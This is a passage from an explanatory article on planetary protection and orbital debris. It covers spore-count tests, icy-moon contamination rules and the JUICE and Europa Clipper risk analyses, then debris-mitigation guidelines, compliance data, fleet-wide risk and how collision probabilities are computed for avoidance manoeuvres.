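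The rocket that launches the spacecraft has a stricter limit on its chance of hitting Mars, 1 in 10,000 over 50 years. Engineers usually meet it by aiming the launch slightly away from Mars, so that the spent upper stage flies past the planet, and letting the spacecraft correct its course after separation. Missions to other destinations also have to consider Mars if a failure could send them into it.

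### How technicians count spores

NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) use nearly the same standard spore test, which Rettberg and colleagues describe. A technician rubs the hardware with a moist sterile swab (for areas up to 25 square centimetres) or a cloth wipe (up to one square metre). Ultrasound shakes the microbes off into sterile water or a rinse solution. The technician heats the sample to 80°C for 15 minutes, which kills most active cells but leaves heat-resistant spores alive, then spreads it on nutrient jelly and keeps it at 32°C for three days. Each spore that grows forms a colony visible to the naked eye.

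The technicians then use the count to estimate how many spores are on the whole spacecraft. *Modeling of recovery efficiency of sampling devices*, a paper on the swabs and wipes, explains that technicians have the time and budget to sample only part of the surface. They also have to allow for spores that the swab leaves behind.

Spores became the proxy in the 1960s, when NASA was preparing the Viking landers. They withstand dryness and heat better than most microbes, so a treatment that kills them should kill nearly everything else. The test is also cheap, needs no special laboratory, and gives project managers a result in three days, soon enough to clean the hardware again.

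Heat is also the main method of sterilisation. NASA baked the assembled Viking landers at more than 110°C for over a day. At a given temperature, dry heat kills a roughly constant share of the surviving spores each hour, so if one hour kills 90%, four hours will leave about 1 in 10,000. Engineers measure this rate on test spores and use it to calculate how long to bake the hardware.

The limit of 30 spores depends on such a calculation. Thirty spores spread over 1,000 square metres average one per 33 square metres, so wiping one square metre would find none about 97% of the time, even if the wipe picked up every spore it touched. COSPAR therefore has builders count spores before the treatment and divide by the known reduction. The result holds only if the organisms on board die as fast as the test spores, and if nobody adds an undeclared payload or reopens the sterile hardware, as engineers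 did with a box of drill bits for NASA's Curiosity rover.

### What the spore count misses

A low spore count shows only that a spacecraft carries few organisms that survive 80°C, breathe oxygen and grow within three days at 32°C on one kind of food. *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that forms no spores, can repair about 100 complete breaks in each chromosome after a very large dose of radiation. It might survive a flight that would kill many spores, but the test is not designed to count it.

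Biologists have grown less than 1% of the kinds of single-celled organisms found in nature, according to the National Research Council's *Binary Decision Trees* (2012). The test therefore probably undercounts even heat-resistant spores. *Performance of Multiple Metagenomics Pipelines in Understanding Microbial Diversity*, a study of a spacecraft assembly room, also lists slow-growing organisms among those the test misses.

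Cleaning can change the ratio of spores to the organisms that the count misses. If that ratio were fixed, the count would be a good index even though it is too low. Spacecraft cleanrooms are dry and short of food, and staff regularly treat them with disinfectants, so the microbes that remain tend to be tough. Rettberg and colleagues report that strains of a single species, all collected at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory during the same sampling campaign, differed greatly in their tolerance of hydrogen peroxide. Even with a complete list of the species on a spacecraft, engineers would not know which microbes could survive the trip.

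The mismatch between the organisms counted and the organisms that matter is greatest for the ocean moons. An organism that could live in Europa's ocean would have to grow below 0°C without oxygen, after surviving years of dryness and radiation. The standard test incubates plates at 32°C in ordinary air, which selects for different organisms. Rettberg and colleagues conclude that the standard tests do not identify or count the species that matter for icy moons. In the 1970s, researchers found cold-loving microbes around the Viking assembly area but none inside it, where their methods could not have detected them.

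Dead microbes can also spoil an experiment. A life-detection instrument may respond to a dead cell or a stray piece of DNA from Earth, but the spore test misses both because neither grows into a colony. A NASA workshop report, *Metagenomic Methods for Addressing NASA's Planetary Protection Policy Requirements on Future Missions*, accepts the spore test for some Mars landers but judges it insufficient on its own for missions that return samples or look for life. The report examines metagenomics, which reads all the DNA in a sample without growing anything. It detects many more organisms than the spore test, but ordinary sequencing cannot distinguish a living cell from a dead one. Researchers can add a dye that blocks the DNA of cells with damaged membranes, though this does not work for every organism. The dye also hides dead cells that a life-detection team wants to know about.

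### Icy worlds: strict unless the mission proves otherwise

Until 2026, COSPAR applied its strict categories to only two icy moons, Jupiter's Europa and Saturn's Enceladus. A few others, including Ganymede and Titan, had a provisional Category II that each mission had to justify. The new policy covers every round body whose outer layer is mostly water ice and lists 27 of them, from Ceres in the asteroid belt to Pluto and beyond. A flyby or orbiter now starts in Category III and a lander in Category IV. A mission can move down to Category II only if its team shows there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that any part of the spacecraft will enter an environment warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years.

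The team cannot pass this test by cleaning the spacecraft, because the test applies to any piece of it, sterile or not. The team must consider the chance of hitting the target or any other body of interest in the same system, assume the worst angle and speed of impact, and estimate how long the ice would take to carry debris down to warmer layers. Heat from the crash does not count unless it opens a connection to those layers.

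If the mission stays in Category III, its team has to meet the same 1 in 10,000 limit for a living organism. Cleaning then helps, because the calculation includes the number of microbes at launch and their survival on the way. A Category IV lander must also meet that limit, and its team has to allow for any part that touches a warm environment being recontaminated during the mission.

Switching the trigger from liquid water to temperature makes the rule less strict for very cold brines, where nothing from Earth can grow. The rule is still cautious, because a layer warmer than −28°C counts even if it is too dry or salty for life. For example, COSPAR treats Ceres as an icy world even though its water activity may be too low for any known organism.

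The default determines what happens when scientists know little. Under the high-seas agreement, a poorly understood machine may go without a full assessment because nobody has enough evidence to require one. Under the icy worlds rule, a mission stays in the strict category unless its team knows enough about the target to justify leaving it. Staying there takes more money and time, which gives the team a reason to study the ice.

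### Ganymede and Europa

Ganymede, the largest moon in the Solar System, probably has an ocean beneath a thick shell of ice. In *Review of Exchange Processes on Ganymede* (2013), Grasset, Bunce and colleagues estimated how long a microbe on the surface would take to reach that ocean. The top of the shell is a rigid lid tens of kilometres thick. A particle drifting through solid ice would take about 300 million years to travel 100 metres. Cracks and ordinary impact craters extend only a few kilometres down. Below the lid, the ice slowly churns, perhaps at 7 metres a year, and would carry a particle 50 kilometres in about 7,000 years.

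That last figure is the shortest plausible time for the churning layer alone, and it is already seven times the 1,000-year period. With the lid included, Grasset and colleagues estimated a few million years. The input values are uncertain, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this decision.

ESA's Jupiter mission JUICE, launched in April 2023, relies on this conclusion. Witasse, Sarri and colleagues (2026), in *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission*, say the current plan is to end the mission with an uncontrolled crash on Ganymede. The nominal mission ends in October 2035. Before the 2026 policy, Space.com's *How the risk of biological contamination could complicate the fate of Europe's Jupiter mission* reported that a move to Category III might force the team to look for a safer crash site, such as an old highland region with thicker ice. COSPAR exempted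 missions already on their way, and its policy cites the Ganymede study as a successful case for Category II.

JUICE will measure the thickness of Ganymede's ice shell from orbit, so the team will know much more about the ice before the spacecraft hits it. A controlled crash would need a separate manoeuvre. If the shell turned out to be much thinner than expected, the team could choose the crash site only if the spacecraft still had enough fuel and responded to commands.

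Europa is harder to clear because its shell may contain pockets of water near the surface, and astronomers using telescopes have seen possible plumes of vapour. COSPAR thinks it would be very difficult to show that debris could not reach a warm place within 1,000 years, so missions there will probably stay in the strict categories. Rettberg and colleagues say that contamination of an ocean could eventually spread around the whole moon, whereas they expect contamination on Mars to remain mostly local.

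JUICE will fly past Europa twice in July 2032, coming no closer than 400 kilometres. To avoid a long analysis of microbes, its team chose to meet the 1 in 10,000 limit by keeping the probability of a crash below it. The engineers added up the probabilities of two kinds of crash. The first would follow a fault shortly before a flyby, such as a switch to safe mode while the spacecraft was on a collision course with Europa. The second would follow a complete loss of control, after which the spacecraft could keep orbiting Jupiter and hit Europa at any time in the next 1,000 years. Witasse and colleagues report that the sum was below the limit.

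This approach pessimistically assumes that every crash causes contamination, but it bases the risk estimate on orbital mechanics instead of guesses about microbes. It works for a spacecraft that only passes by, but a Europa lander is certain to touch the surface, so its builders would have to go back to estimating the biological factors.

### The objection to multiplying guesses

In 2000 a US National Research Council committee worked through an example for Europa. It divided microbes into four groups by their sensitivity to ionising radiation. For each group it multiplied the starting number of microbes by seven factors, including survival of the flight, survival of the radiation near Europa, burial in the ice and growth. The results for the four groups added up to 0.000038, or about 1 in 26,000, below the limit of 1 in 10,000.

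In 2012 another National Research Council committee rejected the method, arguing that nobody could estimate the factors to within orders of magnitude, except possibly the chance of landing on an active part of the surface. An uncertainty of three or four orders of magnitude in the number of microbes at launch makes the calculated risk at least as uncertain. If the risk in the example were off by up to a factor of 1,000 in either direction, it could be anywhere from 1 in 26 to 1 in 26 million.

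The committee also objected that the factors are not independent. Suppose a flight kills 999 of every 1,000 microbes, and the radiation near Europa would also kill 999 of every 1,000 in a fresh sample. Multiplying the two survival rates gives one survivor in a million. But the microbes that survived the flight are the resistant ones, and the radiation near Europa may kill few of them. The real figure could be close to one in a thousand, in which case the calculation would understate the number of survivors nearly a thousandfold.

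Multiplying can instead overstate the risk when all the microbes on a spacecraft land in the same place. If 50 are still alive and the spacecraft has a 1% chance of hitting an active area, the chance that any of them gets in is at most 1%, but multiplying the two numbers gives 0.5, which looks like a 50% risk. The 2012 committee also thought it too pessimistic to assume that any microbe can grow wherever it lands, because most have specific needs.

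It proposed seven yes-or-no questions instead. The first four are whether the destination lacks liquid water, an essential element, tolerable physical conditions or a usable source of chemical energy. The fifth is whether the chance of touching a habitable environment within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. The sixth is whether a lack of complex nutrients would prevent damaged microbes from recovering. A "yes" to any of these six frees the mission from strict measures. The seventh is whether heating the spacecraft to 60°C for five hours would kill every type of organism that could grow there. If so, that mild treatment is enough. If all seven answers are "no", the builders have to sterilise the spacecraft thoroughly or cancel the mission.

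The tree prevents errors from multiplying, but one confident wrong "yes" is enough to release a mission. When factors are multiplied together, a mistaken one only shifts the result. The tree's fifth question also still uses a probability, though one that depends mainly on geology and flight paths.

COSPAR did not adopt the tree. Its 2026 policy still has Category III missions account for the microbes present at launch, their survival on the way and their growth, using cautious values where knowledge is poor. But the new test for leaving the strict category closely resembles the committee's fifth question and is applied before any biology is considered. COSPAR also lets teams present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of using a fixed formula.

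NASA's Europa Clipper team also kept using probabilities. NASA's rule defines contamination as one living microbe from Earth entering liquid water and limits the probability of this to 1 in 10,000. *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024) argues that a requirement written as a probability "demands a probabilistic response". Brener and Cockell give the resulting estimate as 0.0000225, or about 1 in 44,000. If the inputs are right, this is below the limit by a factor of about four and a half, but that margin is much smaller than the uncertainties the 2012 committee described.

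Brener and Cockell accept probabilities for the journey but reject them for what happens after arrival. In their view, conditions determine whether a population grows faster than it dies, which is why a microbiologist whose culture fails changes the growth medium instead of preparing a thousand more flasks. They would compare birth and death rates under the conditions at the destination and estimate how long a population would take to die out. If that time is shorter than the period of exploration, the risk is negligible.

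The distinction is useful, but probability is still needed. There may be a definite answer to whether a microbe can grow in Europa's ocean, but nobody knows the ocean's chemistry, and a probability can express that ignorance. Brener and Cockell also acknowledge that for many microbes nobody has measured the birth and death rates, even under a single stress such as cold. For now, the most reliable calculations are those for JUICE and Ganymede, which depend on flight paths and ice and require almost no biological data.

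### Whether the Mars rules are too strict or too lax

The COSPAR panel's own review, summarised by Cowing (2025) in *The COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy For Robotic Missions To Mars*, links the dispute over Mars to new entrants. Smaller space agencies can now attempt missions, and companies and governments are planning commercial and crewed flights. Each has a reason to want rules that cost less to follow. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a deeper division between conservationist and constructivist views of planetary protection.

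COSPAR itself considers it extremely unlikely that microbes from Earth would multiply on another planet, a view that critics who find the rules too strict can cite. Most of the Martian surface appears hostile to all known life. Meteorites may also have carried living microbes from Earth to Mars long ago, in which case a few more spores would change little. COSPAR applies similar reasoning to samples brought to Earth. When it decides whether samples from a small body need containment, it considers whether equivalent material already falls to Earth naturally.

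The rules exist to protect the search for life, which weakens the meteorite argument. A microbe that arrived on a rock billions of years ago would be a major discovery, but researchers could mistake one carried from a cleanroom last year for such a discovery and waste years of work. This could happen even if the microbe never multiplied or was already dead.

Some biologists find the rules too lax because the spore count ignores dead cells and most living ones, and the 50-year period excludes contamination that becomes a problem later. Whether the rules are too strict or too lax can depend on the mission. For a weather station in dry soil far from any special region, 300 spores per square metre may be more caution than science needs. For a drill that searches for living cells, even 30 spores might be the wrong measure, because the instrument could react to material that spore tests don't detect.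 COSPAR (2024) moved towards case-by-case treatment by replacing "requirements" with "guidelines" and stating that missions may tailor their controls, but it left the technical content unchanged. Tailoring lets a team adopt better measures for a sensitive instrument, but it also lets a team in a hurry negotiate for weaker ones.

Crewed missions make the numerical limits unworkable. A human body carries tens of trillions of bacteria, tens of millions of times the total allowed on a robotic lander, and a crew cannot be sterilised with heat as a spacecraft can. COSPAR says that missions should not relax the goals of planetary protection to accommodate people, but accepts that a crew cannot do all its work in sealed systems and that nobody can fully specify in advance which microbes will travel. It sets no spore limit for crewed missions. Instead, it says that robots should examine any uncharacterised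 site before people enter it, the crew should keep monitoring its microbes, and one crew member should be responsible for planetary protection. Because a crewed mission cannot control the amount of contamination, these measures control where people go and what they learn about it.

Nattermann (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms*, proposes a numerical alternative for microbes that settlers would bring on purpose, for example to manufacture materials or support life. It assumes a worst-case leak and tests, one stress at a time, whether the probability that the organism could keep growing under Martian conditions is below a target of 1 in 10,000. Two engineered organisms met this target, even in large numbers, because of dryness and lack of carbon. This shifts the limit from how many microbes are on board to whether they can grow outside.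 But a mission that multiplied the results of separate stress tests would have to show that they were independent, which was the objection raised in 2012. The method also covers only known organisms, whereas an astronaut brings thousands of untested kinds.

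## Space debris rules: limits that must hold across a whole fleet

COSPAR's limit of 1 in 1,000 for each Mars mission adds up to a large risk only after many missions. Small risks add up much faster in Earth orbit. Operators launched more than 4,000 satellites in 2025, according to ESA's annual space environment report (2026). Debris can also create more debris by hitting other objects. A rule that makes each satellite fairly safe may therefore still allow the total amount of debris to grow.

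### How debris produces more debris

Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described the problem in 1978, in a paper on how often satellites would collide. Collisions create fragments, the fragments cause further collisions, and the number of objects can eventually grow exponentially. A simple equation for one band of altitude shows why:

dN/dt = L + aN² − N/T

N is the number of objects in the band, and L is the number that operators add each year. The factor a reflects how often objects collide and how many fragments each collision produces, and T is the average time that air drag takes to pull an object down. If N doubles, drag removes twice as many objects a year, but there are four times as many pairs that could collide, so collisions produce four times as many fragments. Once N exceeds 1/(aT), it keeps growing even if L is zero. The air is thinner at higher altitudes, so T is longer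 and this threshold is lower.

On 10 February 2009 the working satellite Iridium 33 and the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 collided about 780 kilometres up. Together they weighed about a tonne and a half. ESA lists their break-ups among those that produced the most catalogued fragments, and it still gave those fragments their own categories when it analysed close approaches in 2025.

The catalogue that ESA (2026) updated on 2 November contained about 47,360 tracked objects. About 19,610 were satellites, of which about 15,800 still worked. Most debris is too small to track. Using a statistical model, ESA estimates that in August 2024 there were 1.2 million objects between 1 and 10 centimetres across and another 130 million between 1 millimetre and 1 centimetre. A working satellite can avoid a tracked object, but not an uncatalogued 2-centimetre fragment, which can still destroy it.

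ESA projects the number of objects in orbit 200 years ahead by running each scenario 100 times with different random collisions. In the scenario with no further launches, the number in low orbit still grows because the dead satellites and rocket stages already there keep colliding. In the scenario where present behaviour continues, the collision rate rises exponentially.

To compare scenarios, ESA multiplies each object's chance of a catastrophic collision by the danger its fragments would pose to working satellites, then adds up the results. If current practice continues, the projected total is four times the level that ESA treats as a first target. This is not a worst case, because it assumes that constellations (large groups of satellites working as one system) dispose of at least 90% of their satellites. But the projections in the May 2026 report start from the objects in orbit in January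 2025, and nobody can forecast launches over two centuries. The finding that the total would exceed the target is therefore more reliable than the factor of four.

### What the 2025 guidelines ask of each spacecraft

The IADC guidelines are meant to slow this growth by limiting planned releases of debris, explosions, collisions, and the time spacecraft stay in orbit after their missions. They give special protection to low orbit and to the geostationary band, which extends 200 kilometres above and below the geostationary altitude and 15 degrees north and south of the equator.

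Designers should avoid having spacecraft release objects, such as telescope covers, during normal operations. If they cannot, they should keep the objects few, small and short-lived in orbit. To keep the chance of an accidental explosion within the limit of 1 in 1,000, they should look for every probable fault that could cause one. Explosions and other break-ups without a collision now produce more fragments than collisions do. ESA counts an average of 9.8 accidental break-ups a year over the past two decades, and IADC members have concluded that the observed rate of explosions is too high to control debris.

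Passivation means removing the energy stored on a spacecraft at the end of its life so that it cannot explode. The operator burns or vents the leftover propellant, empties the pressure tanks, disconnects the battery from its charger and cuts power to the flywheels. A tank built to leak before it bursts helps, but the guidelines still call for emptying it.

Post-mission disposal removes a spacecraft from the protected region. In low orbit, the preferred method is to steer it straight into the atmosphere. Otherwise, the operator should leave it in an orbit where drag will bring it down as soon as practicable, and within 25 years. Disposal should have at least a 90% chance of success, with a goal of 99%. Debris that survives re-entry should cause fewer than 1 expected casualty per 10,000 re-entries.

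There is no air drag at geostationary altitude, so operators there move old satellites upwards. The guidelines give a formula for the minimum climb in kilometres:

235 + 1,000 × C × A/m

The first 200 kilometres clear the protected band, and another 35 allow for the pull of the Sun and Moon and for Earth's uneven gravity. The last term allows for the pressure of sunlight, whose effect depends on the satellite's reflectivity C and on its area A in square metres divided by its mass m in kilograms. A satellite with C = 1.3 and A/m = 0.02 must climb at least 261 kilometres. The new orbit must also be almost circular and stay clear of the band for at least 100 years.

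### Making a machine harmless before control is lost

Passivation and disposal are meant to make further supervision unnecessary, since an empty tank cannot burst and a satellite that has burned up cannot hit anything. But the operator usually has to do both while the satellite still responds to commands. Disposal comes first, because a passivated satellite has no propellant to lower its orbit or avoid a collision.

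Operators have a reason to delay disposal, because a satellite that still works is still useful. The guidelines ask them to check regularly for faults that could cause a break-up or loss of control. If they cannot repair such a fault, they should dispose of the satellite and passivate it. According to Stokes in *Update on the ISO Space Debris Mitigation Standards*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) similarly requires operators to reassess whether a satellite can still carry out its disposal before they decide to extend its mission.

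A satellite that suddenly goes silent cannot be commanded to release its stored energy or leave orbit, so its only protection is what its designers and launch planners built in. They can make the battery cells strong enough to withstand a rise in pressure, and they can choose an orbit low enough for drag to bring the satellite down. Below about 650 kilometres, a typical satellite comes down within 25 years without any manoeuvre. Such a "naturally compliant" orbit works even if the radio, computer and engine all fail, although a satellite that still holds stored energy could explode on the way down.

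Satellite defects are especially likely to show up soon after launch, so an ISO specification for large constellations has operators first test new satellites at an altitude from which a failed one would come down on its own in under five years. Only those that pass climb to their working altitude. Experts still disagree about whether every satellite needs this test or only the first batches of a design.

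### From 25 years to five

The 25-year limit was a compromise between slowing the growth of debris and saving fuel. *Space debris modelling and IADC lessons learned*, a personal account by the Italian debris modeller Rossi, calls it a "pragmatic engineering threshold" based on many long-term simulations. In one set of simulations, bringing satellites down immediately took on average about 24% more change in velocity than leaving them in elongated orbits that decayed within 25 years. Fuel reserved for disposal cannot extend the mission, so a stricter limit would have shortened satellites' working lives.

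The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites because they use radio, shortened the limit to five years in September 2022. The FCC explains its reasons in *Space Innovation; Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2024). Opponents of the change relied on a study by NASA's debris office, which found that a five-year rule would reduce debris by only 10% over 200 years. NASA called this "not a statistically significant benefit".

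Supporters answered that this was the wrong measure. Fragments below about 800 kilometres fall within decades, so they hardly affect a total taken after two centuries, but they endanger satellites working there in the meantime. In 25 years a dead satellite circles the Earth about 135,000 times, and operators may launch five generations of spacecraft that each have to keep avoiding it. The old limit had also encouraged companies to crowd into orbits below 650 kilometres, where they could comply without doing anything. The FCC found these arguments persuasive. They show that a limit can bring large benefits that a 200-year total leaves out, though they do not refute NASA's figure.

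The FCC applied the rule to satellites launched after 29 September 2024, including foreign ones that serve the US market. For a satellite that can manoeuvre, the five years begin when it loses the ability to avoid collisions. The FCC refused to exempt failed satellites automatically, so their operators had to request a waiver, which the FCC said it would not grant liberally.

ESA adopted a five-year limit for its projects in 2023, after running its own simulations. It also limited the chance of a collision during those years, because the number of years is only a proxy for the risk.

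### Shorter disposal times or fewer failures

A five-year disposal limit has no effect on a satellite whose disposal fails. *Status of the Space Environment*, by Stevenson, Letizia and colleagues, uses 24 simulated scenarios that combine four time limits (1, 5, 10 and 25 years), three disposal success rates (90%, 95% and 99%) and two shapes of disposal orbit. Each scenario ran from 2022 to 2222 with the same launches and explosion rate. Shortening the limit and raising the success rate each reduced collisions and the growth of debris.

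A formula in the paper allows a rough comparison of the two. The average time that a satellite spends in orbit after its mission is

S × t + (1 − S) × 185

where S is the success rate, t is the time limit, and 185 years is the estimated lifetime of a satellite that fails. The formula gives these averages, in years:

| Time limit | 90% succeed | 95% succeed | 99% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 41.0 | 33.0 | 26.6 |
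| 10 years | 27.5 | 18.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 years | 23.0 | 14.0 | 6.8 |
| 1 year | 19.4 | 10.2 | 2.8 |

With a 25-year limit and 90% success, cutting the limit to five years saves 18 years on average, while raising success to 99% instead saves 14.4. Once the limit is five years, failed satellites account for 18.5 years of the remaining 23-year average. Cutting the limit again, to one year, then saves only 3.6 years, while raising success to 99% saves 16.2. Regulators who have already adopted the five-year limit would therefore gain more from improving reliability than from shortening the deadline further.

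The 185-year figure is the median for objects in ESA's model up to 2017, before most of today's constellations existed. A satellite that fails at a low altitude may come down within a few years, so reliability matters much more at higher altitudes.

Stevenson and colleagues also simulated everyone following ESA's stricter standard. Satellites leave within five years, with a success rate of 90% in general and 95% in large constellations. Working satellites avoid every collision, and explosions cease after 18 years. Together, these measures stop the exponential growth. But because the scenario combines several improvements, two of them nearly perfect, it doesn't show how much the five-year limit would achieve alone.

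### What a limit per satellite allows a fleet to do

Suppose a company operates 10,000 satellites and each one exactly meets the IADC limits. A 90% disposal success rate leaves 1,000 of them derelict, and a 99% rate leaves 100. An explosion probability of 1 in 1,000 per satellite gives ten expected explosions and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of none. If all the satellites eventually re-enter and each just meets the casualty limit, the expected number of people killed or seriously injured is one. The whole fleet complies with the limits even though nobody has decided that ten explosions are acceptable.

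The company also has to replace its satellites. If each works for five years, 2,000 retire every year, and at a 90% disposal success rate 200 of those stay in orbit as derelicts. At a low altitude where drag removes them in five years, the number of derelicts levels off at about 1,000. At a higher altitude where drag takes 50 years, it climbs to 10,000, as many as the working fleet. A success rate that is tolerable in a low orbit can therefore be much too low for a fleet in a higher one.

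These calculations give averages, but a fleet might have no explosions for years and then a series of them. Satellites in a constellation are often near-identical, so a battery flaw in one may exist in thousands. ESA's break-up records include many such repeated faults. Break-ups whose fragments stay in orbit for a long time average 1.5 a year, or 0.4 if unexplained cases and designs with known problems are excluded. An operator who finds a flaw early can sometimes correct it in later satellites, but not in those already out of contact.

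A limit on each machine therefore does not limit the total risk from a fleet. To keep the expected number of explosions below one, the company in the example would need a probability below 1 in 10,000 for each satellite, and a company with 100,000 satellites would need one below 1 in 100,000. A regulator could set a limit for the whole fleet and divide it by the number of satellites, but it would have to include replacements in that number, or the total risk would grow with every generation of satellites.

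The 2025 revision of the IADC guidelines added a section on constellations that recognises this problem but does not solve it. It says operators should keep their satellites well apart from each other and from other constellations, and avoid close approaches where their orbital planes cross. It also encourages them to carry out early operations in sparsely populated orbits with a short lifetime, and to minimise the combined risk from all their re-entries. None of these recommendations sets a numerical limit. Elsewhere, the guidelines say that large constellations may need a shorter disposal time or a higher disposal success rate, and that many operators already plan for disposal within weeks or months.

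### How many satellites comply

ESA estimates compliance from tracking data instead of asking operators, some of whom might not answer. It treats a satellite as retired only after a full calendar year without a manoeuvre, unless the satellite has been steered into the atmosphere. The latest results for satellites in low orbit are therefore for 2024. ESA then calculates how long drag will take to bring the satellite down. Solar activity expands the upper atmosphere and increases drag, so ESA repeats borderline calculations with starting dates spread over the 11-year solar cycle.

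For satellites that reached the end of their mission from 2020 onwards, the shares that met each time limit were roughly as follows:

| Mass of the satellite | Within 25 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | 40% |

Small satellites have a high compliance rate mainly because their operators launch them into low orbits. The results for the 100-to-1,000-kilogram class mostly reflect constellations, and many of their operators also actively lower the satellites. The heaviest satellites, which can produce the most fragments, comply least often. A compliance rate that counts every satellite equally can therefore rise while most of the danger remains.

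The figures are lower for satellites that had to manoeuvre to comply. Over the past decade, the yearly share that met the 25-year limit ranged from 5% to 85%, with a rising trend. For the five-year limit, the range was 5% to 65%. Rocket stages that had to manoeuvre did better, with yearly rates between 45% and 90% for the 25-year limit. Launch companies now steer more than 65% of rocket stages into the atmosphere after launch, up from 10% a decade ago. In the geostationary band, between 70% and 90% of retiring satellites reached a suitable orbit, although 2015 and 2022 were notably worse.

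None of these figures includes passivation, so a satellite could count as compliant while carrying a full tank of fuel. ESA does not try to assess passivation because, from the ground, a satellite venting its fuel can look just like one adjusting its orbit.

### Limits on collision risk and on the whole population

The second condition in ESA's 2023 standard addresses part of the problem by requiring a spacecraft to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting any object larger than 1 centimetre between the end of its mission and re-entry. Engineers divide the spacecraft's predicted descent into steps of 10 kilometres, estimate the collision risk in each using a debris model, and combine the results. At a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the spacecraft would reach the limit in about ten years, compared with two years in a busier orbit where the risk was 1 in 2,000 a year.

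Stevenson and colleagues applied the collision limit to dead objects already in orbit and found many that exceeded it despite meeting the five-year limit, including some with only about two years left in orbit. Large satellites are more likely to exceed the collision limit because they are bigger targets. The collision limit therefore reflects the actual harm more closely than a count of years does, but the result depends on a model of fragments that nobody can track. It also depends on other operators, whose later launches could make an approved orbit more dangerous.

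ESA uses the same measure to decide how strict to be. Letizia, Ventura and colleagues report in *Lessons Learnt from the First 18 Months of ESA's New Space Debris* that 26% of the low-orbit satellites ESA reviewed in 2024 fell into the medium risk class, with natural decay in less than five years and a collision probability below the limit. The other 74% were in the high and very high classes, which have additional requirements. These can include adding features that would let another spacecraft capture and remove a dead satellite. Only ESA's Director General can approve an exception.

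The "cumulative" limit adds up one satellite's risk over time, not the risk of a whole fleet. Ten thousand satellites that each just met it would together have ten expected collisions. For the next edition of its main debris standard, ISO is considering a rule that would add up risk across a fleet. Operators of large constellations would have to calculate the combined probability that their satellites that can't manoeuvre will hit tracked debris, and act if it exceeded a threshold. Other proposals would set a single casualty limit for all of a constellation's re-entries and require a disposal success rate of at least 95%.

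Stokes, who chairs the ISO working group on debris, describes several objections. The 95% figure is "somewhat arbitrary", and the IADC has not formally endorsed it. Experts have not agreed how far apart neighbouring constellations should be, and a fixed distance could let one company block others from a whole region of space. Opinion in the group therefore favours a limit on collision probability. Agreement may also take a long time, since ISO members needed about 20 years to accept the casualty limit of 1 in 10,000 for a single re-entry.

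A more ambitious proposal is to set a capacity for the whole orbital environment and count every mission's risk against it. ESA's index could serve as the unit. ESA's target is the risk that would result if launches had stayed at their 2014 level and 90% of spacecraft had left within 25 years. It compares this with the 1.5°C limit for global warming, but acknowledges that any such target is "a subjective choice". Rossi thinks researchers still need to rigorously define the "safe operating region" that a capacity limit should protect.

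If governments agreed on a total, they would still have to divide it. Giving shares to whoever applies first would favour companies that already have large constellations, while reserving shares for countries without satellites would leave useful orbits empty for years. A cap on new missions would also do nothing about most of the present danger. ESA attributes about 96% of the current index to objects that no longer work, and the largest part of that to old rocket stages. Owners can no longer command these objects, so removing them before drag brings them down would require other spacecraft.

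## Decisions made on board: collision avoidance, rover driving and safe modes

Working satellites have to steer around dead satellites and rocket stages until somebody removes them. Regulators cannot list those encounters before launch, so they and the operators can only agree on a rule for handling them. In the largest fleet, software applies that rule without waiting for a person. Rovers and deep-space probes also apply limits by themselves, though usually simpler ones, such as a line on a map or a minimum battery voltage.

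### From tracking data to a manoeuvre

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. NASA's handbook for satellite operators (2026) divides the response into three steps. In the first, screening, the US military compares a satellite's predicted path with the paths of all catalogued objects and reports any that will come within a chosen distance. The operator then estimates how likely a collision is. If the risk is too high, the satellite changes its orbit, usually by firing a thruster.

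The operator has to estimate a probability because nobody knows exactly where either object will be. Radars and telescopes see most objects only a few times a day, and air drag varies between sightings. Software fits an orbit to the sightings and calculates how large the error could be. The two objects typically pass at about 10 kilometres per second, so analysts ignore the direction of that motion and consider only the sideways distance between them. If the possible error is equal in both sideways directions and much larger than the objects, the probability of a collision is approximately

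P = (R²/2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²)

R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in each direction. The formula multiplies the area of a circle of radius R by the probability density at distance d from the centre of a bell-shaped distribution.

If R is 10 metres and d and σ are both 300 metres, the probability is about 3.4 in 10,000. NASA recommends acting above 1 in 10,000, so the satellite should move. The manoeuvre should reduce the probability to about 3 in a million or less and must not push any other conjunction above the threshold.

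Manoeuvring early saves fuel. A speed change of one centimetre per second moves a satellite about 2.6 kilometres along its orbit after a day, but less than 200 metres after an hour. But the estimated risk behind most alarms falls as new tracking data arrive, so an operator who waits often does not need to manoeuvre. A human team can weigh this trade-off case by case, whereas engineers have to settle it in advance when they write the software for a satellite that decides by itself.

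### How worse data can make an encounter look safe

If σ in the example is 3,000 metres instead of 300, the probability falls to about 5.5 in a million. An operator using NASA's threshold would not move the satellite, even though nothing has changed except that the tracking is ten times worse. The table shows the results for other values of σ and compares them with the stricter threshold that SpaceX uses for Starlink, its fleet of internet satellites.

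| Error σ | Collisions per million such encounters | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | practically 0 | No | No |
| 100 m | 56 | No | Yes |
| 300 m | 337 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 48 | No | Yes |
| 3,000 m | 5.5 | No | Yes |
| 30,000 m | 0.06 | No | No |

The probability is low in the first row because the data are good enough to rule out a collision. In the last row it is low because the object could be almost anywhere, and only a tiny fraction of those positions would lead to a collision. Engineers call the second effect probability dilution.

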